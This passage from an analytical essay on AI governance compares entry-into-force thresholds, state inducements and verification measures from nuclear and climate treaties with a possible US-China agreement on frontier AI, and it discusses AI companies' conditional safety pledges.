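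Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Scher and colleagues describe one possible path to a treaty that starts with joint declarations and secure communication channels, with binding limits only later. The current talks resemble those first steps. They are little evidence of whether either government would accept limits, because both would give up much less by agreeing to an incident channel.

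### Companies that wait for their rivals

Some AI companies make their restraint depend on what their competitors do. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework let the company adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

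A treaty threshold commits a government to restraint once enough others have joined, whereas under these conditions a company is free of restraint when a rival is too close or less careful. If two companies with a policy like Anthropic's are equally advanced, neither has to pause. Each company can also rewrite its policy without the others' consent.

Calls for joint restraint grew in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

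The pledges on evaluators contain no promise to slow down once certain rivals agree to do the same. A pledge with such a threshold might start a pause only when five named developers have accepted it, so any one of them could prevent the pause by refusing. A government could remove that veto for companies in its own territory by passing a law.

### What might persuade a state to hold back

A state that hosts data centres might accept money or investment in return for monitoring them, particularly if it has no leading developer of its own. The United States and China would be harder to persuade, because each may want the technology more than anything the other could offer.

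Access to American chips is an obvious inducement for China, but it carries a risk similar to that of giving Russia emission allowances, because it would give China more of what the agreement is supposed to limit. Access to chips in monitored facilities, used only to run existing models, would be safer. Scher and colleagues suggest this kind of access as a reason for countries to join.

It might not be enough for China. McGuire thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, in which case the agreement would take away its chance to lead. China might also object, as India did to the test ban, that a freeze would preserve the existing inequality, since American companies could keep using their better models. American opponents could argue instead that a limit would let China catch up. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their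 plan.

Neither government is known to have received a serious offer in exchange for a limit, so their public statements do not show whether they would accept one.

### A named pair or a longer list

A treaty that requires ratification by only the United States and China is safer than one that requires many states. If each required state independently had an 80 per cent chance of ratifying, a treaty requiring two states would enter into force 64 per cent of the time, and one requiring ten only 11 per cent. The two countries would also lose little by waiting for each other, because a limit on only one of them would slow development by months at most.

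A threshold weighted by computing capacity might not require China's ratification. Suppose the United States had 70 per cent of world capacity, China 15 per cent and everyone else 15 per cent. A 55 per cent threshold would make the United States indispensable, but the treaty could enter into force without China. China would become indispensable only if the threshold were above 85 per cent, and the other states could then also block the treaty if they all stayed out.

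The United States and China could deposit their instruments together, as they did for the Paris Agreement. Even if the entry-into-force clause named both countries, this would stop one from asking for more after the other had committed itself. It would not help if the US Senate refused its consent, nor would it show that either country was complying.

### Whether these precedents apply to AI

A critic could argue that nuclear and climate treaties offer few lessons here, since an AI agreement might depend on only two governments. They could negotiate the whole agreement directly, without the problems of 44 separate vetoes. If either refused, no treaty would be worth having, whatever its entry-into-force clause required.

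The wording of the entry-into-force clause probably does matter less when so few states are essential, but holdout power remains even with few parties. Russia alone delayed the Kyoto Protocol, and a minority of the US Senate can still block a treaty that both presidents want.

The pace of AI development is a more serious objection. Even the Paris Agreement took almost eleven months from adoption to entry into force, longer than the estimated American lead over China in AI. A state that delayed ratifying an AI treaty could use the time to build more capable systems, so waiting might benefit it far more than it benefited Russia. The states named in the treaty might also no longer be the right ones by the time it took effect.

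Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing to apply the limits provisionally from the day they signed, but a government that wanted to keep developing AI would probably refuse. Because AI is changing fast, the lesson about delay is more important, but the timetables of earlier treaties are a poor guide.

Verification is the hardest part to compare. A threshold assures a government that its rival has ratified, but not that the rival will comply. Scher and colleagues would require owners to use monitored facilities for any chip cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They think this is practical because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips, but better algorithms could reduce that number.

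*Treaty-Following AI* lists intrusive monitoring and legal loopholes among the obstacles to agreements on AI. It proposes AI agents that carry out instructions unless doing so would breach a treaty. Governments would still need a way to check that their rivals had built their agents this way.

Earlier treaties are therefore a better guide to bringing an AI agreement into force than to whether it would work afterwards. The two questions are linked, because a government that doubts it could catch a rival cheating has good reason not to ratify. A monitoring system that both sides had tested before ratification might remove that doubt, but a trade concession would not.
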